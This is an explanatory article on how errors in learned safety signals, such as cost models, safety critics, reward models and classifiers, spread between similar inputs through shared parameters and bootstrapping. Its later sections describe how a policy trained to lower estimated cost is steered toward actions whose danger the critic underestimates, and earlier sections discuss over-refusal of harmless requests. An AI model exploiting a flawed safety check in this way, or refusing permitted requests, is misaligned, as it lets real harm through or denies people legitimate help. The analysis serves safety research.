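# How Errors Spread Between Similar Inputs in Learned Safety Signals

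## What learned safety signals are and why their errors are not isolated

A learned safety signal is a number that a trained model computes to estimate how dangerous, harmful or acceptable an input is. The input might be a robot's position and speed, its planned movement, a question to a chatbot, or the chatbot's draft answer. During training, developers include the number in the objective so that the system learns to avoid whatever scores badly. Once the system is in use, software can block an action or substitute a safer one when the number crosses a threshold.

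Hand-written rules would be easier to inspect, but they cover too few cases. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning to be Safe* that it is easy to tell when a robot has fallen or dropped an object, but hard to write down formally which conditions lead there. So developers train a neural network on examples instead. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples. The network uses the same parameters for every input, so a correction at one input, even a mistaken one, also shifts the outputs at others, especially similar ones.

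### Reinforcement learning with a limit on cost

Many of these signals come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the system observes a state (such as a walking robot's joint angles, speed and tilt) and takes an action (such as a set of motor commands). The rule that maps states to actions is the policy. Each action brings a reward, a number for how well that step went, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because a discount factor between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

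Reward is immediate, while the value of a state is the total discounted reward the system can expect from that state onwards. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing the two among the common pitfalls, since a state with a poor immediate reward may still lead to good rewards later. Two of the safety signals below differ in the same way.

Reward alone is a poor guide to safety. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a self-driving car, which must not risk a collision to shorten the trip. The usual remedy is to record a second number at each step, a cost, and to cap it:

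$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is the cost, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $d$ is the limit, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over the runs that the policy produces. The goal is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the expected total cost at or below $d$.

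The cap applies to an average, so a policy that behaves well on ninety-nine runs and badly on the hundredth can satisfy it. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Safe RLHF* when they applied the constrained formulation to language models. Ideally, every answer to every prompt would have stayed within the limit, but they judged that hard to achieve with reinforcement learning and constrained the expected cost instead. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later variants, including one that replaces the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability.

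In a simulator the cost can be exact, because the program computes when two objects collide. Elsewhere a network has to estimate the cost, and the estimate can be wrong.

### Five signals

A cost model is a learned estimate of the immediate harm of a state, action or response. If someone asks a chatbot how to clear a blocked drain, an answer that recommends mixing bleach with an acid should get a high cost, and one that recommends a plunger should get a low cost. Dai and colleagues trained such a model on human judgements. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, marked it safe only if it was harmless in all of them, and ranked pairs of answers by harmfulness. The model learned to give harmful answers positive numbers and harmless answers negative numbers.

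A safety critic estimates the total future cost that follows from a state and action. When a walking robot scuffs a foot, a cost model could correctly output zero because nothing has gone wrong yet. As Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, the robot may fall several steps later. Their critic estimates whether it will get through a fixed number of coming steps without failing. The critic that Srinivasan and colleagues trained estimates the probability of a future failure, and their system discards any candidate action whose estimate exceeds a threshold. This probability equals the total future cost, apart from discounting, if a failure costs 1, everything else costs 0 and a failure ends the run.

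The constraint weight sets how heavily cost counts against reward. A standard way to solve the constrained problem is to turn the cap on cost into a penalty, so the policy maximizes reward minus the weight times the cost above the cap. The weight changes during training. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual behaviour, in which the weight tends to rise while the policy violates the constraint and to fall otherwise. The simplest version uses one weight for every state, while a multiplier network outputs a separate weight for each state.

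A reward model learns from preference judgements to score responses or behaviour. For example, someone reads two drafts of an apology and picks the better one. After training on many such choices, the model can score a draft that nobody has rated. In the standard set-up, which *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes, each training example contains a prompt, two candidate responses and a label for the preferred one, and training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. Only differences between scores carry information, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality. A reward model becomes a safety signal when harmlessness is part of what the raters prefer.

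Last, a safety classifier estimates whether a request or an output is harmful and triggers a block or a fallback. A spam filter does the same job for email.

### One entry or shared parameters

The simplest way to store any of these judgements is in a table with one entry per input. Errors in a table are isolated, because an engineer can correct the entry for one state without changing any others. But what the system learns is isolated too, so the entry for a state it has never visited contains nothing useful, even if the system has learned a lot about the state next to it.

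Tables also become impossibly large. Bista gives the example of a robot with six variables: two for position, two for velocity, the battery level and the distance to an obstacle. Cutting each variable into only 20 steps and allowing five actions gives $20^6 \times 5$, or 320 million entries. With ten variables, there are more than 50 trillion. Position and speed are continuous, so no finite table can hold them exactly, and using finer steps makes the table even larger. Text has the same problem, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but a chatbot's designers cannot list the sensible ones in advance.

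Function approximation replaces the table with one set of shared parameters that produces an output for any input. It assumes, as the 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* states, that similar states in a large, smooth space generally have similar values. Where this assumption holds, what is learned from one state also applies to many similar states.

Spillover is the change in a signal's output at one input caused by training it on another. Zhao (2020), in *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning*, describes it as a dilemma. Because there are far more states than parameters, making estimates more accurate at one state generally makes them less accurate at others, but the same update may also improve estimates at similar states and speed up learning considerably. Spillover also weakens mathematical guarantees. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better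 Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that some learning methods converge exactly to the true values when each state has its own entry, because the updates are independent, but that sharing parameters makes exact convergence difficult.

A designer could not remove spillover without losing the reason for using a network. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) argues that a network with no interference between states could not extrapolate at all. The same thesis found that the amount of interference varies a lot with the training method. Networks that learned values by temporal-difference methods, which train an estimate partly toward the network's own later estimate, had weak interference and updated almost like a lookup table. In networks trained to choose actions directly, by policy-gradient methods, an update at one state had a larger effect on other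 states. So errors in safety signals do not always spread far. For a small update, the strength of the effect between two inputs depends on a quantity called the tangent kernel.

### Missed dangers and false alarms

A safety signal can mistakenly rate a dangerous input as safe (a missed danger) or a safe input as dangerous (a false alarm). A reward model, for example, misses a danger when it scores a harmful answer too high and raises a false alarm when it scores a harmless one too low.

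Missed dangers and false alarms cause different kinds of harm. A missed danger allows what the signal was meant to prevent. The robot takes the step and falls, or the chatbot gives out the dangerous instructions. A false alarm makes the system less useful. The robot takes a detour around a safe patch of floor, or the chatbot refuses to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a drug. A chatbot that refused every request would miss no dangers, but it would be useless. Dai and colleagues point out that a refusal may count as safe while helping no one.

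Because a fall can be much worse than a detour, some designers deliberately bias the safety signal toward caution. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that a robot explores more cautiously. This is sensible when failures are catastrophic, but a robot that stays away from a safe region never collects the experience that would show the region is safe.

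Chatbots receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones, so even a low error rate can block many legitimate requests: 1% of a million is 10,000. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes Anthropic's production classifiers, accordingly reports refusal rates on ordinary traffic alongside resistance to attack.

### Wrong labels, missing data and later disturbance

Two signals can make the same mistake for quite different reasons, and the reason determines what would fix it.

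Wrong labels are errors in the training examples themselves, so a network can be wrong because it fits an example perfectly. Preference data contain many of them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) traces them to tired annotators, personal standards of judgement, and AI judges that favour long answers containing false statements. It gives noise rates of 3.58% for HelpSteer and 47.77% for SHP, two datasets with human labels. A rate near one half would make the SHP labels little better than coin flips, so that figure probably reflects differences of taste as well as mistakes. For spillover, the location of the noise matters more than the rate. Disagreement concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts, so the neighbours of a wrongly labelled example are more likely than average to have wrong labels too, and cannot be relied on to correct it.

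Wrong labels arise differently in robotics. Srinivasan and colleagues describe what happens if a critic learns from all of a robot's experience, including the early period when the robot moved more or less at random. The robot makes one careful move, follows it with several reckless ones and falls. Because the careful move preceded a fall, the critic learns to rate it as unsafe.

When data is missing, a network can err even if every training example is correct, because none is close enough to the input. It still outputs a number, with no indication that the number is a guess. Ju and colleagues warn that a single classifier can be overconfident in regions of the state space with little data. Preference datasets for language models can have similar gaps. *From Approximation to Emergence* observes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the reward model may learn crude refusal patterns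 or formatting preferences and little about subtle falsehoods. Adding many more examples of the same kind would not help.

Later training can disturb judgements that used to be right, because updates for other inputs change the parameters they share. As a robot's walking improves, for example, it falls less often, so fresh training data consist almost entirely of safe steps, and the critic can stop detecting failure modes it had already learned. Ju and colleagues counter this by storing unsafe examples separately and drawing a fixed share of every training batch from them. Zhang and colleagues report the same problem with constraint weights: as the policy changes, training can erase valid penalties for states that are still hazardous.

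Relabelling corrects wrong labels but does not fill gaps in the data. New data can fill a gap, but training on them may disrupt what the signal has already learned. Spillover contributes to all three problems. It spreads the error from a wrong label to similar inputs, bases the signal's output in a gap on the nearest examples, and lets training on one case undo what the signal learned from another.

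### What counts as nearby

For spillover, two inputs are "similar" or "nearby" when they are close in the network's internal representation, meaning the intermediate numbers that the network computes from an input on the way to its output. This can differ from closeness in the world. Two positions a few centimetres apart, one on a ledge and one past its edge, differ greatly in danger. A good representation keeps them apart, but a poor one may not. Closeness in the representation can also differ from closeness in meaning. A question about how to prevent a poisoning shares most of its words with a question about how to cause one, while two versions of the same harmful request in different languages share almost none.

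*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) offers some evidence that errors follow this internal geometry. The study used a learned classifier to decide when to push a language model toward refusing, and tested this method on Gemma, Qwen and Llama. In all three, the harmful prompts that the models still answered lay closer to the classifier's boundary between harmful and harmless than those the method corrected. Harmless prompts that the models newly refused also lay closer to the boundary than those they continued to answer.

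Position does not explain every failure, though. In most of Qwen's remaining failures, the classifier had correctly flagged the prompt, but the model answered it anyway.

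## How one training update changes the output at similar inputs

When a training step is small, a short calculation gives the size and direction of the spillover from one input to another.

### The tangent kernel

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the signal's output at input $x$, where $\theta$ is the list of all the network's parameters. Training compares the output with a label $y$ and computes a loss $L$, a number that grows with the mismatch. Half the squared error, $\tfrac12(f-y)^2$, is a common choice. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how much the output at $x$ would change per unit change in each parameter. One step of gradient descent on the example $(x,y)$ changes the parameters to

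$$\theta^{+} = \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}\,\nabla_\theta f(x)$$

where $\eta$, the step size, is a small positive number. With half the squared error, the loss derivative is just $f(x)-y$, the current error at $x$.

Now take a second input, $x'$. Every parameter has moved a little, and the output at $x'$ is more sensitive to some parameters than to others. Multiplying each movement by the matching sensitivity and adding up the results gives

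$$f(x';\theta^{+}) - f(x';\theta) \;\approx\; -\,\eta\; K(x',x)\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x)}, \qquad K(x',x)=\nabla_\theta f(x')\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x)$$

The quantity $K$ is the tangent kernel. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) derives the formula in the same way. The formula depends on the error at $x$ but not on the correct answer at $x'$, so if a safe input and a dangerous one have the same kernel value with $x$, the update moves both outputs by the same amount.

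The kernel is large when the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ depend on the same parameters in the same way. It is zero when the outputs have no parameters in common. When it is negative, raising one output lowers the other. For a lookup table, the kernel is 1 between an input and itself and 0 otherwise, so an error at one input does not spread to others.

Shared parameters alone do not make an update's effect strongest at nearby inputs. For example, the straight line $f(x)=wx+b$ has the kernel $xx'+1$, so a training step at $x=1$ changes the output at $x'=10$ $11/2 = 5.5$ times as much as it changes the output at $x=1$.

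### A false alarm at three metres

Suppose a robot has a cost model whose only input is the distance to an obstacle. Every distance in the example is truly safe, so the right output is 0 everywhere, and the model starts out correct. Then one wrong label enters the training data: a cost of 1 at 3 m. Let the kernel be

$$K(x,x') = \exp\!\big(-(x-x')^2/2\big)$$

with distances in metres. A real network's kernel would be less tidy, but this one has the typical shape, with a peak at the training point and a smooth decline on both sides.

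The error at 3 m is $0-1=-1$, so a step of size 0.5 adds $0.5\,K(x',3)$ to the output at every distance $x'$. The increase is 0.50 at 3 m, 0.44 at 3.5 m, 0.30 at 4 m and 0.006 at 6 m, so one wrong label produces a false alarm about two metres wide.

Next, the model trains on a correct label of 0 at 4 m. Its output there is now 0.30, so a second step of the same size subtracts 0.15 at 4 m, and this correction also spreads, subtracting about 0.09 at 3 m and 5 m. The first step had added only 0.07 at 5 m, so the output there drops slightly below zero.

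If training alternates between the two labels until the model fits both exactly, the output becomes $1.58\,K(x,3)-0.96\,K(x,4)$. The table compares this with the earlier stages.

| Distance | After one step on the false alarm | False alarm fitted exactly, no other data | False alarm and the correct zero at 4 m both fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| 3 m | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
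| 3.5 m | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| 4 m | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| 5 m | 0.07 | 0.14 | -0.37 |
| 6 m | 0.006 | 0.01 | -0.11 |

The correct label at 4 m reduces the false alarm's effect between 3 m and 4 m but increases it at 2 m. Because that label pulls the output down at 3 m, training has to push it up harder there to hold it at 1. The stronger push also raises the output at 2 m, where no label on the near side counteracts it.

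The error changes sign beyond 4 m. This does no harm here, because 5 m really is safe, but with a fixed kernel the shift would be the same whatever the true cost at 5 m. If that cost were 0.3 and the model had already learned it, training would lower the output there to about -0.07, so a false alarm at one distance would have caused a missed danger two metres away. Adding a second correct zero, at 2 m, does not fix this, as the output then falls to about -0.55 at both 1 m and 5 m.

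### Outputs that are probabilities

Safety classifiers and language models output probabilities. The network first computes a score, called a logit, for each possible label or next word, and a function called softmax converts the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give the matching formula for how a step on $x$ with label $y$ changes the log-probabilities at $x'$:

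$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \;\approx\; -\,\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x')\;\mathcal{K}(x',x)\;\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

Here $\pi$ is the list of predicted probabilities, and the gap $\mathcal{G}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the logits. For the usual cross-entropy loss, the gap equals the predicted probabilities minus the label, written as 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. Suppose a classifier gives a harmless prompt a 90% chance of being safe, but the training data wrongly label it harmful. The gap then has size 0.9 for each class. If the classifier had given a 10% chance instead, the size would have been 0.1. A wrong label therefore pushes the logits hardest when the classifier was confident in the correct class.

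The kernel $\mathcal{K}$ now has one entry for each pair of classes, but it still turns the gap at $x$ into a change in the logits at $x'$.

The factor $\mathcal{A}$ depends only on the current prediction at $x'$. It subtracts the average push, weighted by the predicted probabilities, from each logit's push, so a push that raises every logit equally has no effect. Suppose an update raises a neighbour's "harmful" logit by 0.1 and lowers its "safe" logit by 0.1. Its predicted probability of being harmful would rise from 10% to about 12%, or from 50% to about 55%. Prompts near the classifier's boundary shift the most, and they are also the ones where a small shift can change the decision.

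Ren and Sutherland demonstrate the formula on handwritten digits. A training update on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" for images of a 9, which look similar, and barely affected images of a 0. Over many updates these effects built up, and the network gave images of a 4 extra probability of being a 9. It also mixed up 5 with 3, and 8 with 5.

For a language model, the kernel depends on the responses as well as the prompts. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples, and regularly measured the probabilities of alternative responses to 500 of the prompts. ChatGPT's rephrasings of the training answers became more likely at first, although the models never trained on them. The rephrasings later became less likely, as the models concentrated probability on the exact training answers. Random strings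 of words, for which the researchers expected a very small kernel, became less likely from the start.

In one result, training a model on the answer to question B also made that answer more likely as a response to question A. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may explain some hallucinations, in which a model uses facts or phrases from the answer to a different question. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula, simplified to the first token of the answer, to the refusal of harmless prompts.

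Probability can also move between outputs that have little in common. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer and lowering that of the rejected one. Ren and Sutherland found that when the rejected answer was already very unlikely, lowering its probability further also reduced the probability of almost every response they tracked, including the preferred one. The lost probability went to whichever output was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect. It arises because probabilities must sum to 1, and it occurs even in simple logistic regression.

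### How a wrong label wins in the end

Over a full pass through the training data, the push on the model's output for any one example is the sum of the pushes from its own label and from all the other examples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren's doctoral thesis, uses this sum to explain what happens to an example with a wrong label. It describes an experiment with a small network and three classes of artificial data, for which the true probabilities were known.

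The network's prediction for a wrongly labelled example first moved toward the truth, then went to the wrong label. Early in training, the gaps between predictions and labels were all about the same size, and correctly labelled neighbours influenced the prediction more than the example's own label did. As the network learned the neighbours, their gaps shrank and they influenced the prediction less. The gap for the wrong label was still large, so that label then had the most influence. A larger network trained on photographs behaved similarly, though Ren had to smooth out a lot of noise to see the pattern.

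In the obstacle example, training continued until the model fitted the false alarm exactly, so its output at 3 m had to match the wrong label. If training had stopped earlier, the neighbours would have had more influence on that output. But stopping earlier only helps when most of the neighbours have correct labels.

### Where the formula breaks down

The formula omits terms that grow with the square of the step size. Suppose a network's output is $uvx$, where the parameters $u$ and $v$ both equal 1, and the label at $x=1$ is 2. With a step size of 0.05, the formula predicts a rise of 0.1, and the true rise is 0.1025. With a step size of 0.5, it predicts a rise of 1, and the true rise is 1.25. A step ten times larger makes the error a hundred times larger. Ren argues that the omitted terms matter little over one or a few steps when the learning rate is small, and that the common practice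 of capping the gradient's size helps. Over long runs, the omitted terms can become important.

The kernel also changes during training, because the gradients depend on the parameters. It stays constant only in idealized cases, such as infinitely wide networks; *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) tracks how it changes in networks of finite width. In the digit experiments in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, the kernel's size changed a lot, but the ranking of which digits most affected which others stayed fairly stable after an unstable early period. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but that its directional structure is remarkably stable, and concludes that a kernel computed before fine-tuning remains a reliable guide to which training data will be useful. *Linearization Explains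 Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise analyses fine-tuning with a simplified model whose gradients stay fixed at their starting values.

These results support using the kernel to predict which inputs will have the largest change in output after an update. They provide less support for using it to predict the size of each change after thousands of steps.

The effect of an update also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. The derivation assumed plain gradient descent, but most large networks are trained with methods such as Adam, which scale each parameter's step separately and carry over part of the previous steps. Because of this carried-over part, called momentum, an example from several steps ago can still change the output at $x'$, even if the kernel between $x'$ and the current example is zero. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022),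 in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that real updates can differ significantly from the gradient products for this reason. The alternative to relying on those products is to perform the update and measure how the output changes.

### Local elasticity

He and Su did this in 2019. They call a network locally elastic if an update at $x$ changes the output a lot at similar inputs and only a little at dissimilar ones. Their measure is the change at $x'$ as a fraction of the change at $x$:

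$$S_{\text{rel}}(x,x') = \frac{|f(x';\theta^{+})-f(x';\theta)|}{|f(x;\theta^{+})-f(x;\theta)|}$$

In the obstacle example, $S_{\text{rel}}$ is 0.61 between 3 m and 4 m. The size of the error at $x$ cancels out, and for small steps the step size does too, leaving roughly $|K(x',x)|/K(x,x)$.

In one experiment, they trained networks to tell apart two classes of points arranged along curved shapes in space. They then compared $S_{\text{rel}}$ for pairs of points with the distance between those points along the shape. On a shape resembling a wavy ring, the correlation was -0.97, so influence fell almost steadily with distance. On a second shape made from boxes, it was -0.92. For linear networks of the same size, which lack the nonlinear step between layers, the correlations were only -0.48 and -0.14.

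He and Su attribute the difference to which neurons are active. In the nonlinear networks they used, a neuron outputs zero unless its input is positive, and updates don't pass through an inactive neuron. Similar inputs activate many of the same neurons, so they share more of the parameters that an update changes than dissimilar inputs do. In a linear network, every neuron is always active, and the effect of an update can grow with distance, as in the straight-line example.

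The test on real images was more indirect. A network was trained to separate a mixed group, such as 5s and 8s, from other digits, with no labels distinguishing the 5s from the 8s. If local elasticity holds, training on a 5 should change the output for other 5s more than for 8s, so the measured influence should be enough to sort the mixed group. Sorting 5s and 8s by $S_{\text{rel}}$ was 75.9% accurate, compared with 50.4% for a standard clustering method, 51.0% for a linear network, and 50% for guessing. For 5s and 9s, sorting by $S_{\text{rel}}$ was 89.3% accurate.

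The results were less consistent elsewhere. For 3s and 5s, $S_{\text{rel}}$ did no better than chance, although a variant based on the tangent kernel reached 71.5%. On small colour photographs, the best pair of classes reached 63.0%, and most were in the fifties. A simple three-layer residual network also seemed to lack the effect. He and Su's evidence of local influence is therefore strong for clean geometric data but only modest for photographs, where "similar" is much harder to define.

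In *Neurashed*, Su (2021) later measured changes in the logits of a much larger image network, VGG-19, trained on the ImageNet photographs. The effects were larger between similar animals, such as tigers and leopards, than between dissimilar ones. Su attributes this to images of similar animals using many of the same learned features. An update that strengthens the features of a leopard also strengthens most of the features of a tiger, but fewer of those of a brown bear.

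### How the reach of an update changes during training

*Dynamics of Local Elasticity During Training of Neural Nets* (Dan, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tracked this effect during training and found different patterns in regression and classification. In regression, a network learns to output a number, as a cost model does. The regression experiment trained a five-layer network to compute a simple function of 50 random inputs. Throughout training, an update at one point tended to affect nearby points more than distant ones. But $S_{\text{rel}}$ was low at first, rose rapidly while the network's error was falling, and then stayed high. This means that late updates changed the output at other points more, relative to the change at the training point, than early updates did.

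Late updates do not necessarily do more damage overall, because $S_{\text{rel}}$ is a ratio and most updates are small at every input once a network fits its data well. The exception is a new example with a large error, such as a wrong label added to a well-trained cost model. The relative reach of that update may also be at its widest.

In classification, the trend was the opposite. Dan and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on house numbers and on small photographs, and replaced $S_{\text{rel}}$ with a measure of how much the whole list of predicted probabilities changed. An update's influence on other images of the same class stayed roughly constant, while its influence on images of other classes fell steadily. The original $S_{\text{rel}}$ did not show this difference on the same networks. The conclusion therefore depends on the measure, which is a reason for caution when comparing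 studies.

### Weak spread in bootstrapped value networks

Many safety critics learn by temporal-difference methods, which train a value network partly on its own estimates for later states (bootstrapping). These networks can behave quite differently from the image classifiers above.

In *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020) measured interference, which they define as the inner product of the loss gradients at two examples. If the product is positive, a small gradient step that reduces the loss on one example also reduces the loss on the other, and if it is negative, the step increases the other loss. They also computed the inner product of the output gradients, which is the tangent kernel.

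The main comparison used three Atari video games and measured how each update changed the loss at states up to 30 time steps before or after the one trained on. When a network learned by regression to copy the values of an already trained agent, an update also improved the estimates at nearby states, especially within about ten steps. With Q-learning, a standard bootstrapping method, the improvement was more than ten times smaller and faded faster with distance. With two of the optimizers tested, updates made nearby estimates slightly worse.

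A further experiment tested whether bootstrapping was responsible by varying how much the targets relied on the network's own estimates. TD($\lambda$) controls this with a setting, $\lambda$, between 0 and 1. At 0, the target uses one observed reward and then the network's estimate, while near 1 it uses almost entirely observed rewards. As $\lambda$ approached 1, the gradients at neighbouring states became more alike. Since the games and the data stayed the same, bootstrapping is a likely cause.

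Lyle and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Any pattern of errors across states is a sum of simpler patterns, some smooth and some jagged. In a table trained by bootstrapping, they show that the error in pattern $i$ shrinks over time $t$ as

$$\exp\!\big(-t\,(1-\gamma\lambda_i)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Here $\lambda_i$, unrelated to the setting in TD($\lambda$), describes how the pattern changes from one state to the next. It is 1 for a pattern that is the same everywhere and -1 for one that flips sign at every step. With $\gamma=0.99$, the constant pattern shrinks at a rate of 0.01 and the flipping pattern at 1.99, about 200 times as fast. Training on observed totals would correct both at the same rate.

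A network trained by bootstrapping therefore has to fit the jagged parts of its target first, which requires learning to treat neighbouring states differently. Lyle and colleagues argue that this effect persists. When they trained networks on jagged targets and then on an ordinary value function, the networks did poorly at states between the training points.

The update rank measures how broadly a network shares updates between states. To compute it, researchers update the network on each state in a set separately and record how much each update changes the value at every state in the set. The numbers form a square grid, with a row for each update and a column for each affected state. In a lookup table, only the diagonal is nonzero, so the grid has the highest possible rank, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. If the network had one parameter, every update would produce the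 same pattern up to scale, and the rank would be 1. A high rank therefore indicates that the network memorizes states separately, while a low rank indicates broad sharing.

On Atari games with frequent rewards, the update rank of value networks started low and rose significantly over the first several million frames. Lyle and colleagues compared value networks with networks that choose actions on a separate set of 16 games. When the two networks shared no parameters, the value network's update rank was markedly higher in every game, at least early in training.

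A cost model trained directly on labels resembles the regression networks, so its errors probably spread to nearby inputs. A bootstrapped safety critic may spread each update much less.

Neither team measured a safety critic, though, and critics could differ from game-playing networks. Lyle and colleagues found that the update rank stayed low in games where the agent received no rewards, so updates continued to spread widely. Safety costs are often zero almost everywhere because failures are rare, so a critic trained on them may behave more like the networks that received no rewards. Even where each update has little effect at other inputs, errors can still spread through bootstrapping, because a critic's estimate at one state becomes part of the training target for the state before it.

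## Safety critics: how local errors become underestimated danger

An error in a safety critic can spread to similar inputs and, through bootstrapping, to earlier states. Training the policy to lower estimated cost makes this worse, because it tends to steer the policy toward states and actions whose danger the critic underestimates.

### Across similar states and back through time

Write $\hat Q_c(s,a)$ for the critic's estimate of the total future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Suppose the action brings an immediate cost $c$ and leads to state $s'$, where the policy would choose $a'$. Training then moves the estimate toward the target

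$$y = c + \gamma\,\hat Q_c(s',a')$$

or toward $c$ alone if the run ends there. By the tangent-kernel formula, a small step of size $\eta$ changes the estimate at any other state and action $(x,u)$ by about

$$-\,\eta\;K\big((x,u),(s,a)\big)\,\big(\hat Q_c(s,a)-y\big)$$

An error can enter through the kernel $K$ or through the target $y$.

A delivery robot works in a building with polished floors. It has taken thousands of safe steps on dry floor and very few steps on wet floor, which looks almost the same to its camera. Because of this similarity, each update on dry floor also lowers the critic's cost estimate for wet floor, an effect called spillover. If one wet patch always makes the robot fall, which incurs a cost of 1 and ends the run, the critic might still estimate a cost of only 0.2 for stepping onto it.

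Bootstrapping instead spreads errors backward to the states that come earlier, even if they look nothing like the state where the error began. Suppose the robot goes from a doorway to a ramp and then to the wet patch. The doorway and the ramp add no cost of their own, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the critic learns a future cost of 0.198 for the ramp and 0.196 for the doorway, when the correct values are 0.99 and 0.98. A lookup table would also pass the error back this way. In general, an error of size $e$ contributes $\gamma^k e$ to the estimate $k$ steps earlier, so the shortfall of 0.8 at the wet patch is still about 0.48 fifty steps back.

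In a network, errors from each of the two routes can spread further through the other. The low estimate for one doorway spreads to similar doorways, and some of those may lead to a staircase. The same two routes also slow corrections. After a fall, the target for the wet patch is 1, but the estimate for the ramp stays low until training returns to the ramp and uses the corrected value. Every new batch of steps on dry floor also pulls the wet-floor estimate down again.

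### Why the policy finds the missed dangers

Even if a critic's errors average zero, its estimates for the chosen actions will be too low on average when the policy favors actions with low estimates. Suppose a state offers five actions, each with a true future cost of 0.5, and the critic's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Each estimate is right on average, but the lowest of the five averages 0.384, because the smallest of five standard normal draws averages -1.163. A policy that picks the action with the lowest estimate therefore underestimates its cost by 0.116 on average, and the action is no safer than the other four.

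*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes how this selection bias arises in training and how bootstrapping enlarges it. Whenever the constraint weight is above zero, training pushes the policy toward actions with lower estimated cost. The estimates for those actions then become targets for earlier states.

The shortfall builds up over successive choices. Suppose the robot makes two earlier choices, each among five actions that all lead to the same next state at no immediate cost, and every estimate has a fresh error of the same size. The average shortfall is 0.116 at the last choice, 0.231 at the choice before it and 0.345 at the first. At the first choice, the true cost is 0.49, but the lowest estimate averages about 0.145. This assumes the errors persist. With enough experience of every action, a table would average them out, but a network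 that has to fit many other states with the same parameters may not.

Overestimates of danger don't build up in the same way. A policy tends to avoid actions with high estimated costs, so those estimates seldom enter a target (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025, *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*). But the policy does choose actions whose danger the critic has missed, particularly if they also bring a high reward. The robot then gathers the experience that would correct the estimate, but only by taking the dangerous action.

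Errors in cost estimates also do more damage than errors in reward estimates. A reward estimate can be far from the true value and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, as Wu and colleagues point out, but a cost estimate has to be accurate in absolute terms because training compares it with a fixed limit. If the limit is 25 and the true cost is 26, an estimate of 24 makes the constraint weight fall when it should rise. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same argument about systems that learn only from a fixed dataset and so cannot try an action to check whether they underestimated its cost.

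### Errors that several actions share

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful for a neural network. Five actions in the same state share most of their input, so an update for one will often change the estimates for all five, and their errors will be correlated.

Let every pair of errors have correlation $r$. Each error then splits into a common part with standard deviation $0.1\sqrt{r}$ and a separate part with standard deviation $0.1\sqrt{1-r}$. The common part raises or lowers all five estimates equally, so it has no influence on which is lowest. The selection bias comes only from the separate parts:

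$$\text{bias} \approx 0.116\,\sqrt{1-r}$$

At $r=0.75$ this is 0.058, half of what it was. Spillover between actions therefore reduces selection bias.

The common part remains, however, and at $r=0.75$ its standard deviation is 0.087. Suppose the system blocks any action with an estimate of 0.4 or more, so it should block all five. At least one action gets through in 58% of such states if the errors are independent, but in only 16% if they are fully shared ($r=1$). When fully shared errors let one action through, however, they let all five through, which would happen in only about one in ten thousand states with independent errors. Independent errors would also scatter the estimates, hinting that something was wrong. With fully shared errors the estimates agree perfectly, so comparing the actions does not reveal the error.

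A policy also chooses where to go, which can bring selection bias back. If five equally dangerous corridors replace the five actions, and errors are fully shared within each corridor but independent between corridors, the arithmetic is the same as before. The corridor with the lowest estimate looks 0.116 safer than it is, and every step along it looks equally safe.

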